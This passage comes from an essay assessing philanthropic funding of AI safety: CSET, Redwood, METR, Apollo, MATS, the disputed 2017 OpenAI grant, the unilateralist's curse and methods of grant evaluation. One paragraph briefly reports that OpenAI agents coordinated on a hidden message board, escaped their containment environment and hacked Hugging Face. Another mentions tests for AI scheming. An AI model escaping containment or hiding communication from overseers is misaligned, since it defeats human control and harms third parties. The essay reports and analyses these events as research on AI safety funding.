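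CSET's influence on government is easiest to see in the careers of its staff. Matheny joined the White House in 2021, and several colleagues also took national security jobs. CSET had studied China's dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 the US government restricted sales of that equipment and advanced AI chips to China. The research probably helped officials design the restrictions, but the government had its own reasons for wanting them.

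Other funders would probably not have built a centre as large as CSET. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* credits CSET with helping policymakers respond to the rapid growth of AI, but Hewlett's 2024 grant was for $275,000.

Even if CSET changed American policy a great deal, it could have either reduced or increased catastrophic risk. Muehlhauser, who investigated the 2021 CSET grant, asked in a 2020 post whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would reduce the danger or move AI development to countries with lower safety standards (quoted in Berger and Oehlsen, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*). Similarly, the chip restrictions may slow the development of dangerous systems in China, but they may also make it harder for the American and Chinese governments to cooperate on safety.

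### Outside scrutiny of AI companies

The clearest practical results so far come from groups that investigate and test AI systems. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and OpenAI asked Redwood and METR to help investigate. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The agents had coordinated on a hidden message board before reaching systems outside the closed environment meant to contain them.

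Redwood studies how to detect and contain AI systems that might work against the people using them. It received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

Berger told Semafor that this kind of safety infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". That is plausible for an independent group of Redwood's size. Companies and governments might have built some of this expertise, but companies have a stake in the results, and Berger said government institutes had struggled to keep their staff.

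The Next Web raises the separate concern that fortunes made from AI companies may soon pay for much of the scrutiny of those companies. If the companies' share prices fell, funding for outside investigators could shrink too.

METR began in 2022 as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, and became independent in 2023. It measures what AI systems can do without human help. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared the six to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

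OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish their own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo started with eight people in May 2023. Manifund, whose regrantors were among its early funders, credits it with the first experimental tests for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Manifund also says its own $335,000 was less exciting than some of its other grants because larger funders had already given $2 million. The larger grants probably did more to get Apollo started.

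Outside access to AI companies is a substantial achievement for a field that had only a handful of organisations in 2015. It lets independent researchers look for dangers that a company has missed or would prefer not to publicise. But the companies still decide how much outsiders can see, and a finding reduces risk only if someone acts on it.

Testing can also fall behind the technology. Berger noted in March 2026 that METR was struggling to continue one of its best-known measurements because AI systems had become too good at the tasks. METR reported in November that it had added harder tasks.

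### Did the grants help the companies?

Berger's favourite example of an early bet that grew is MATS. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he says it began as a side project of students connected with a Stanford group, who thought software engineers needed a summer programme to prepare them for AI safety. It started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now accepts 4% to 7% of applicants and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

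That figure overstates MATS's effect, because the programme selects people who already want to work in the field. If half of the alumni now working in AI safety would have done so anyway, MATS added about 40 people to the field for every 100 fellows. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate. Even 40 in 100 would be an impressive return on the original $250,000, although other grants have paid for most of the programme's growth since then.

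MATS alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies. In its 2016 review of MIRI, Open Philanthropy had already suggested that safety researchers might do the most good at top AI laboratories, and that safety research was most promising when it stayed close to the most advanced AI work. People who believe the companies are creating the danger see a downside in safety researchers joining them, because talented staff make a company more capable and may also make it look more responsible.

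The field was so small that a few people's choices mattered a great deal. Of the four advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers, Amodei and Chris Olah later co-founded Anthropic, now a leading AI company. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and Jacob Steinhardt co-founded Transluce. METR and Transluce now inspect AI companies. Open Philanthropy also funded OpenAI directly in 2017, which remains one of its most disputed decisions.

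A related criticism is that safety research has made AI more powerful. Christiano, another winner in the 2015 competition, was the lead author of a 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers on training AI systems with human feedback. The researchers hoped the method would help people give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used it to train its language models to follow instructions, which helped make ChatGPT a commercial success and brought much more money into AI.

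Companies would probably have developed something similar anyway, since they had strong commercial reasons to make their models useful. A model that follows instructions is also easier to control. The early grants can only have paid for a tiny share of AI's progress, since spending on data centres alone passed $200 billion in 2024. But small sums can matter when they support the right researcher at the right time, as hits-based funders themselves argue. If these funders claim credit for safety breakthroughs that grew from small grants, they cannot reasonably dismiss the possibility that small grants also sped up AI.

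### The funder's own verdict

Berger told Semafor that Coefficient Giving's early bets on AI had "aged really well". He had worked on global health and at first doubted that AI safety was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed, so he was not defending his own idea. In his 2026 letter, he says the organisation "jumpstarted" the field. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review makes the more modest claim that the field is better prepared to help companies and policymakers than it would otherwise have been.

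The modest claim, that the early grants sped up work on AI safety, is easier to accept. Musk and Tallinn were already funding the field in 2015, and many more people would have taken it up anyway after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. But the grants probably let some researchers and organisations start earlier, so they had already spent several years on the problem when companies and governments began looking for help.

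Coefficient Giving was also right to take AI seriously early. Its estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 seemed bold in 2016 but looks cautious now. The rapid progress of AI supports its judgment that the problem was important, but is little evidence that it funded effective ways to solve it.

Berger has also acknowledged disappointments. He later thought that the early technical grants had discouraged staff, who were then too slow to notice that better AI models were making safety research more productive. Some grants may therefore have failed partly because researchers did not yet have systems on which to test their ideas.

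Policy work had also gone worse than Berger expected. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to assess risks before releasing a model, and the US Senate's forums on AI led to no meaningful legislation that year. He had not predicted how strongly opponents would organise against safety rules, and he wondered whether some advocates had overstepped. California passed a different AI safety law, SB 53, in 2025.

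Berger and Oehlsen regard disagreement among their grantees as a strength. Two groups they had funded published papers with opposing findings on whether language models make biological attacks easier. Supporting rival views is sensible when nobody knows which is right, but it means that grantees' activity and influence are poor evidence of lower risk. MIRI wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, while other grantees help companies develop it more safely. If one side's strategy is badly wrong, its influence could be harmful.

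The trend in AI accidents will not show whether the grants worked either. More capable systems can cause more serious incidents even if safety research is working, and better testing can reveal problems that would once have gone unnoticed. Neither the Hugging Face hack nor the investigation that followed shows whether the grants made a catastrophe less likely.

More useful evidence would come from decisions that changed because of a grantee's work, such as a company delaying a model after an outside test or fixing a fault its own staff had missed. The assessors now inside Anthropic and OpenAI could document such cases if the companies let them publish the details.

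## What if a bet does harm?

If a grant can only succeed or achieve nothing, even a tiny chance of success gives it a positive expected value, leaving aside its cost. A grant that might do harm can have a negative expected value, because a donor, unlike an investor, has to count damage to other people.

The $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is worth 500 deaths prevented. Suppose it might also cause a disaster that kills 50,000 people:

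- 0.5% chance of disaster: 500 − 250 = 250 deaths prevented
- 1% chance of disaster: 500 − 500 = 0
- 2% chance of disaster: 500 − 1,000 = −500, or 500 extra deaths

This small chance of serious harm is the grant's negative tail. Few people can tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance, but here that difference determines whether the grant is better or worse than doing nothing. Misjudging the chance of success by the same 1.5 percentage points would change the grant's value by only 75 deaths.

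Making more grants doesn't solve the problem. Fifty independent grants like this one, each with a 1% chance of disaster, should produce five hits on average. But there is about a 40% chance of at least one disaster, and a single disaster cancels out ten hits.

Karnofsky's 2016 shortcut partly accounts for harm, since it calls for more caution when a misguided project could do more damage. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said Open Philanthropy tried to be somewhat conservative about negative effects. Before a big decision, staff would look for possible harms until further work stopped being useful, then go ahead if the benefits still seemed larger. He thought some unintended harm was unavoidable. Weighing benefits against harms in this way is sensible for a funder acting alone, but it works less well when several funders could each pay for the same project.

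### The most optimistic funder decides

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits, but only one person had to think it was a good idea for the damage to happen.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this story to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides, so harmful projects happen too often. This can happen even if everyone wants what is best for the world and nobody's judgment is biased.

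Suppose a project's true value is −1. Each funder's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and each funder pays for the project if its estimate is positive. A single funder makes this mistake when its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If p is that probability and N is the number of independent funders, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N:

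- one funder: 16%
- five funders: 1 − 0.84^5 = 58%
- ten funders: 1 − 0.84^10 = 82%

Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less. A funder that backs a project after several others have rejected it should likewise worry that it has overvalued the project.

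The unilateralist's curse complicates the case for more funders in AI safety. Having more independent donors makes it more likely that someone will fund a good idea that another donor misjudged, but also more likely that someone will fund a bad idea that others rejected.

### What the remedies cost

Bostrom and colleagues first suggest that the people who could act should share their information and reasoning. This may settle the disagreement, but it takes time, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous to share.

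A funder can also adjust its own estimate. If true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, as in GiveWell's early model, an estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5. If the funder then learns that four other funders independently examined the project and judged it harmful, its best guess should fall to about −0.5. The other funders' decisions matter much less if they turned the project down because they were busy or had other priorities.

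Funders who cannot compare their assessments can set a higher bar. Under the same assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two potential funders should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54. With four funders, the bar rises to 1.

Finally, everyone can agree to follow a group decision even if they disagree with it. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where the attendees agreed on guidelines.

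The table compares some decision rules in the simple model. The good project has a true value of 1.

| Who decides | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead | Chance that the good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five funders | 58% | More than 99.9% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Giving every funder a veto almost always stops the harmful project, but it also blocks the good one 58% of the time. This is the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic funder now decides.

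A majority vote looks nearly perfect only because the model assumes that the funders make independent errors. If most experts share a mistaken objection to an unusual idea, a vote will repeat their mistake. The unusual proposal in the earlier committee example, which would persuade 30% of people, has an 83% chance of being funded if each of five funders can act alone, but a 16% chance if a majority must agree. Hits-based giving depends on funders being able to act alone, so a rule strict enough to stop most harmful projects would also stop many of the neglected ideas that hits-based giving is meant to find.

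*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that a general rule of caution would prevent too much good. It cites Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, among those who did good by defying the people around them. Loyalty, fear of punishment and lack of money already discourage independent action, so the essay recommends basing caution on evidence of specific harms.

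Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical record may support acting alone, but they suspect that successes are easier to remember than failures. They also accept that the unilateralist's curse may have done some good by offsetting excess conformity. They think there is less excess conformity in modern science, which rewards originality.

A funder can reasonably apply different standards to different risks. If the worst likely result of a project is wasted money, one enthusiast should be enough to approve it. If the project could speed up a dangerous technology, the funder should find out who has rejected it and why, and should need a much better reason to go ahead.

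### The OpenAI grant

The most disputed example in AI safety is Open Philanthropy's grant of $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI, founded in late 2015, was then a non-profit that mainly did research to advance AI. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that the grant would begin a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but it based its case on the influence it expected to gain.

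OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger arrangement. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that might build transformative AI, and considered OpenAI and DeepMind the leading candidates. If the technology arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over what happened than groups working only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead, so it expected a close relationship to be more useful than any particular line of research.

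Open Philanthropy's reasoning was hits-based. It wrote that it was willing to spend a lot for a fairly small chance of a very large impact. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what their designers intend.

The published case covered the harm the grant could do in much less detail. It mentioned an earlier disagreement over whether distributing AI widely would be safe, but did not discuss whether the money or the endorsement might speed up AI development. Staff may have considered this privately, since they wrote that their full thinking would be too hard to convey. Even so, Karnofsky's own method calls for asking what a project could do at its worst, and speeding up AI was an obvious possibility for a grant to an organisation trying to advance it.

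Open Philanthropy consulted others before deciding, which is a recommended remedy for the unilateralist's curse. It spoke to AI laboratories, safety organisations and its technical advisers, though two of those advisers worked at OpenAI.

### The missing review

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a more thorough one after three years. In the final review, it would ask whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one.

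Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published an in-depth review of its three-year grant to OpenAI. Magnuson (2022) asked about one in *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, more than two years after the grant period ended. Magnuson had searched for a review without success, and no reply identified one. Magnuson also found no later grants to OpenAI and guessed that Open Philanthropy had judged the grant unfavourably. However, OpenAI had less need for donations after 2019, when it created a company that could raise money from investors.

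Staff may have carried out a review without publishing it. Directors usually have to keep board discussions confidential, which would have made it hard to describe what Karnofsky had achieved. But the board seat was the main reason for the grant, so Open Philanthropy could have foreseen that it would struggle to show the results.

### What became of the board seat

In 2021 Karnofsky left OpenAI's board. His wife, Daniela Amodei, had recently helped to found Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. According to Wikipedia's *Helen Toner*, he invited Toner to replace him. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and was then director of strategy at CSET, a Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded. OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment that September, more than a year after the three-year grant had ended.

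In November 2023 Toner and three other directors removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. Former directors later testified that he was removed for his lack of honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman blamed miscommunication and a breakdown of trust. He returned five days after his removal, following employee protests. One of his conditions was that the old board leave (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner resigned, and in an interview she publicly accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Hetzner, 2024).

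Toner's board seat let her help vote out the head of one of the world's leading AI companies, but the directors could not make the decision last once the staff turned against them. In 2017 Open Philanthropy explained what Karnofsky would argue for on the board, but not what would happen if the directors and the rest of OpenAI disagreed about something fundamental.

The removal might have lasted if the directors had prepared better or explained it sooner, so its reversal does not prove that the seat was worthless. But any influence the grant had bought through the seat was gone within a week.

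The board now has less independence from the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the successor to the non-profit that received the grant, shares all but one of its board members with the company. Altman runs both. When a lawyer asked him in court whether he could fire himself, he eventually answered that he had "no present intent of doing so."

### Influence at a low price

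Four months before the crisis, Remmelt (2023) started a forum discussion, *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, in which Ryan Greenblatt defended the grant. He thought it was quite likely Open Philanthropy's best grant ever in terms of counterfactual impact. In his view, the board seat had made OpenAI easier to influence and led it to emphasize alignment more, at a very low price. The main downside he could imagine was that the grant had encouraged people from the effective altruism movement to work at OpenAI, though he guessed that this was good on balance too.

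Nick Laing replied that Greenblatt had left out the most important risk. If the grant had contributed even 0.001% to speeding up the race to build dangerous AI, Laing thought it could have done more harm than good. Greenblatt answered that making the race 0.001% faster would be an excellent trade if it also made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, but he thought the actual increase was probably far greater. Laing guessed that even a 0.1% increase would outweigh the benefit of the extra focus, but was very unsure.

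If dangerous AI would otherwise take 15 years to arrive, speeding it up by 0.001% would bring it forward by a little over an hour, and speeding it up by 0.1% would bring it forward by about five and a half days.

Greenblatt estimated that people who shared the movement's concern for the long-term future had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. He thought most of them would have worked there without the grant. If the grant was responsible for 1% of their effect, it brought advanced AI forward by about two to eleven days. So even by its defender's figures, the grant could have stayed within Laing's limit or exceeded it.

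There is even less evidence for the 5% increase in focus. A commenter in the same discussion thought the grant had succeeded because OpenAI had just promised 20% of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligent AI. But the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years. Will Aldred noted that the computing power used to train AI was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew as fast, 20% of its 2023 level would be less than 0.1% of its 2027 level. OpenAI dissolved the team doing the research in May 2024.

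### Money and legitimacy for a race

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the main harm of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was the endorsement it implied. The grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, so Hoffman thought OpenAI hardly needed the money and wanted Open Philanthropy's public support instead. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so people deciding where to give or work might conclude that AI safety experts approved of OpenAI.

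One commenter objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and plenty of talented applicants, so it hardly needed Open Philanthropy's approval. Another pointed out that having $1 billion pledged is not the same as having the money.

The second commenter was right. OpenAI has since disclosed that its non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Based on those round figures, the grant was about 22% of its donations. It also came at a difficult time, because Musk stopped his quarterly donations in 2017. According to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026), OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but got just under $50 million, and Good Ventures was among the major donors. If Good Ventures paid the scheduled $10 million that year, it provided about a fifth of the total.

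These figures weaken Hoffman's argument that OpenAI was mainly after an endorsement, but they do not make the grant look safer. Hoffman had replied to the commenter that if the money did matter, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation that was making AI more dangerous.

The donor's side gives a more reassuring account, based on correspondence from the time and a later conversation with Karnofsky. OpenAI already existed, and there was effectively no chance that lacking the grant would have stopped it from getting started. Without the grant, it would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019, or its other donors might have given more. On this account, the grant did not speed up AI and may have slowed it down.

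A sceptic of this account compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract large investors. With the grant, OpenAI would have had $135 million and a 74% chance of at least one such result. Without it, OpenAI would have had $105 million and a 65% chance. But if OpenAI could have had access to the full $1 billion, the grant would have made almost no difference.

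The urn is a crude model. As the donor's side replied, investors often back a research company because of its people and smaller signs of progress. OpenAI was short of cash in 2018, which makes it less likely that it could easily have collected the rest of the pledge, but more likely that it would have turned to investors earlier. Microsoft later invested $13 billion, more than 400 times the size of the grant. The grant money alone is therefore unlikely to have sped up AI very much. By Greenblatt's estimates, the people the grant encouraged to work at OpenAI mattered far more.

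In the 2023 interview, Karnofsky disagreed that the grant had done more harm than good. He accepted that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents, and that it probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also thought people should judge the grant separately from OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to gain a say in early decisions.

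It is less clear how highly he rated the grant. In the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript, he says he doesn't look back on it as "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". The sentence makes more sense without "don't", so he probably meant that it was one of the better grants. He said this before the board crisis.

The favourable verdict was easier to defend in early 2023 than it is now. The grant's main intended benefit was lasting influence over OpenAI, and the board seat no longer provides any. Some of Karnofsky's work on the board may have had lasting effects, but without a public review there is little evidence of what it changed. The harm is also uncertain, and may be no more than a few days of lost preparation time. It is therefore unclear whether the grant, one of the field's largest early bets, was good or bad overall.

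### Investing in other AI companies

Donors worried about AI have also invested in the companies building it. Remmelt lists Tallinn and Musk as early investors in DeepMind, and Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX as investors in Anthropic. FTX invested $500 million, almost 17 times as much as Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI. MIRI also indirectly helped DeepMind, whose founders pitched to Peter Thiel, their biggest early investor, at a MIRI conference.

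The usual defence of such investments, much like Karnofsky's defence of OpenAI, is that someone will build powerful AI, so it is better if the leading companies take the dangers seriously. This may be true of each company considered alone. But a new company needs only one group of founders and a few investors who believe it will do more good than harm, so the unilateralist's curse applies. Each new competitor also gives the others a reason to hurry. Concern about DeepMind was one reason for founding OpenAI, and former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic.

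An investor who backs a careful company should consider how the company affects its competitors as well as how it behaves. If a new company makes its own systems safer but leads three rivals to spend less time testing, the investment could increase overall risk even if the company keeps all its promises.

### When the harm comes from the funder

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that Sam Bankman-Fried launched in early 2022 with money from his cryptocurrency business. It quickly became a major funder of AI safety and other work on the long-term future. FTX went bankrupt that November, having misused billions of dollars of its customers' money. The fund's staff resigned, and many grantees never received what they had been promised. Some who had been paid faced demands to return the money.

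The fund had supported many different projects, but they all depended on the same business. Grantmakers could not have discovered this danger by investigating the applicants more carefully. Some of the harm also fell on people who had nothing to do with the grants, including customers who lost access to their savings.

Bankman-Fried's crimes were separate from the fund's decisions about which projects to support, so the collapse is not evidence that its grants were bad bets. It does give grantees reason to seek money from several unrelated funders, and to keep enough in reserve to survive losing one. They also have reason to ask where a donor's money comes from, although the answer may not reveal much. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, apparently recorded before the collapse, Karnofsky named Bankman-Fried alongside Moskovitz and Tuna as billionaires who wanted to do as much good as possible.

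## How can speculative grants be evaluated?

A long shot's success or failure doesn't settle whether it was a good bet, so evaluators have two questions to answer about a grant. The first is whether the grant made sense given what the funder knew when making it (ex ante evaluation), and the second is what came of it (ex post evaluation). A hits-based funder needs both kinds of evaluation, because it expects many failures and can't treat each one as a mistake.

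AI safety grants are unusually hard to evaluate after the fact, because the catastrophe that funders want to prevent would happen at most once. If it did happen, it would be too late for funders to change their grants.

### Estimates and forecasts

The most direct way to evaluate a grant before making it is to roughly estimate its expected value. One manager of the Long-Term Future Fund suggested a common unit for AI safety, the "micro-doom", which is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a research project has a 20% chance of producing a good test for deceptive AI. If it does, there is a 30% chance that a leading company will adopt the test, which would lower the risk by 100 micro-dooms. The project's expected value is 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 micro-dooms. In the earlier example, where $10 billion lowers the risk by one percentage point, $1 million buys one micro-doom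 on average, so this project would be a good buy at any price below $6 million.

The figure of 100 is an untestable guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but a reviewer can check within a few years whether the test worked and whether a company adopted it. The manager who suggested the unit later decided that accurate estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative judgment. That is a reason to distrust the total, but the separate steps are still worth writing down.

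Written forecasts cover only the steps toward a grant's goal that someone can check. When Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that the Berkeley centre would reach a certain size and reputation within two years, anyone with access to the centre's budget and the advisers' opinions could later check whether it had. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, also attaches numerical predictions to the grants it recommends. A funder learns more if it also forecasts the results of some projects it rejects, since many of them go ahead with money from others.

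### The argument over rubrics

In 2025 the former head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed after several funders turned it down, argued that AI safety funders choose grants by instinct. The critic had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where federal law required a written scoring rubric. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing all the apartments it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the criteria that could not be measured by counting, and everyone could see the final ranking.

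The Center for AI Policy got much less feedback from its funders. In its rejection, Open Philanthropy mentioned doubts about the group's political skill and lobbying record, but no standard that the group had failed to meet. Longview wrote that it had found more promising opportunities, and the Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter. The critic also looked up the grantmaking staff of five large AI safety funders and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation.

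The letters support the complaint about feedback, although a rejected applicant is not a neutral judge. Open Philanthropy had published criteria, such as track record and cost-effectiveness, without explaining how much each one counted. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund gave each application a score from −5 to +5, which showed how much they liked it but not why, and funded those whose average passed a threshold, at one point 2.9.

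The main objection to rubrics is that they would screen out the unusual projects that hits-based funders want. A Long-Term Future Fund manager wrote that grantmakers, like startup investors, should not use a simple rubric, and preferred to ask whether each plan would work. Applicants may also focus on raising their scores. For example, an advocacy group can hold hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff if the rubric rewards meetings.

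Simple arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose a rubric gives up to ten points each for the size of the possible benefit and the chance of success.

| Project | Chance of success | Deaths prevented if it works | Expected deaths prevented | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 100 | 90 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| Long shot | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

The long shot has 11 times the expected value but scores lower, because no project can get more than ten points for its size. A funder could avoid this by multiplying its estimates instead of adding points. The critic suggested letting grantmakers overrule the score if they wrote down why. Those written exceptions would be especially useful to a later reviewer, since they would show where a grantmaker had relied on personal judgment.

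Rubrics suit homelessness grants better than AI safety grants, because shelters do similar work and an inspector can count their beds. An AI safety funder has to compare applicants as different as mathematicians and lobbyists. The critic therefore makes a stronger case for giving applicants specific reasons for decisions than for scoring them with a rubric.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had recommended $288,000 for the Center for AI Policy in 2024, uses numbers in a different way. Its "S-process" (short for simulation process) lets a donor divide money among advisers who disagree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and a former participant's account describe the main steps:

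1. An applicant first asks for a "speculation grant", a quick grant from one of a group of people with budgets for this purpose. Only applicants who get one are guaranteed full consideration.
2. The donor, Jaan Tallinn, chooses a group of recommenders. In 2024 there were 12, with six in a main track and three each in tracks focused on fairness and freedom.
3. For each application, every recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do. The curve slopes downwards because the first dollars usually matter most.
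4. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much he wants to rely on each of them.
6. Software works out the grants that follow from all these curves, and Tallinn makes the final adjustments.

Suppose a recommender has $150,000 to allocate. Applicant A's first dollar is worth 10 units of good, and the value falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. Applicant B's first dollar is worth 6, falling to zero at $300,000. The software gives A the first $80,000, at which point A's next dollar is worth 6, the same as B's first. It then divides the remaining $70,000 so that the value of the next dollar stays equal for both. A ends with $100,000 and B with $50,000, and the next dollar to either would be worth 5.

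The result depends heavily on how much money each applicant seems able to use. If A convinces the recommender that it could use $400,000, its curve falls half as fast, and A gets the whole $150,000. The former participant, whose round distributed $9.6 million, warned that the process rewarded groups for asking for a lot. A careful recommender can correct for this by changing the shape of the curve, but the participant thought people didn't do so nearly enough.

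An application to the S-process needs only one enthusiastic recommender with money to allocate, which avoids the usual problem with committees. In 2024 the Topos Institute's $213,000 recommendation came entirely from the freedom track. The Charter Cities Institute got $119,000 even though more than one recommender publicly opposed the grant. An artificial recommender that averaged everyone's curves controlled only $1.69 million of the $19 million recommended. The drawback is the unilateralist's curse, since the most optimistic recommender can be the one who is wrong.

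The process also leaves a detailed record, and recommenders may publish both their first and final curves. A later reviewer could see who was excited about a project and who changed their mind. But a curve only shows how a recommender ranked one use of money against another, so the reviewer still could not tell what the recommender had expected the project to achieve.

Lightcone Commons, a newer platform from the organisation behind LessWrong, uses the same technology to serve many donors. It records its evaluators' recommendations so that donors can decide whom to trust. Those records will be much more useful if they include predictions that can turn out wrong.

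### A review of 23 grants

The best-known outside review of speculative AI safety grants, Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, covers two of the fund's grant rounds. In 2021, about two years after the grants were made, Sempere sorted 23 of them by how well they had gone.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
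| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven grants did at least as well as expected, which is 48% of the total, or 65% of the 17 grants with enough information to judge. If all six unknown grants had succeeded, the figure would be 74%. The unknown grants were also larger, at about $48,000 each compared with $30,000 for the others, so the review is less informative about larger grants.

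Sempere searched only Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each recipient, to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time. Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. An empty search did not always mean failure, because follow-up on some of the grants showed that a few recipients had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

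Two of the verdicts are public. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view and rated the grant more successful than expected, but admitted that nobody knew whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000 and stayed open until it could support itself. It was rated as successful as expected, though that verdict relied on the organiser's own account.

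Sempere found the success rate disappointing at first, but suggested that it might show the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The rate can't show whether it was, because hits-based giving depends on how much good the best grants did, and the review's top category includes both projects that went slightly better than expected and enormous successes. The fund had published reasons for these grants, some of them opaque to Sempere, but the review does not compare results with odds that the fund had set in advance. Sempere instead had to judge what a reasonable person would have expected, already knowing what had happened.

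People who had already done the kind of work they proposed did significantly better than those who had not, and this pattern seems more useful. It supports Coefficient Giving's newer preference for strong track records, though a fund that followed that preference strictly would favour people who could afford to start without pay.

### The grant that grew 53 times

In August 2023, four of Manifund's regrantors together gave $143,000 to the researchers who soon founded Timaeus. The team wanted to find out whether "developmental interpretability", which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training, was worth pursuing. In 2026 Timaeus merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

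Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) values the early grants as if Timaeus had been a startup:

- Timaeus gets 20% of the credit for Resolution's grant: 0.2 × $160 million = $32 million
- Timaeus had raised $599,700 from all donors in 2023: $32 million ÷ $599,700 = 53
- the regrantors' stake grew at the same rate: 53 × $143,000 = $7.6 million

That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting since the programme began. The calculation treats all donations in a year as one round of investment and assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of itself each year.

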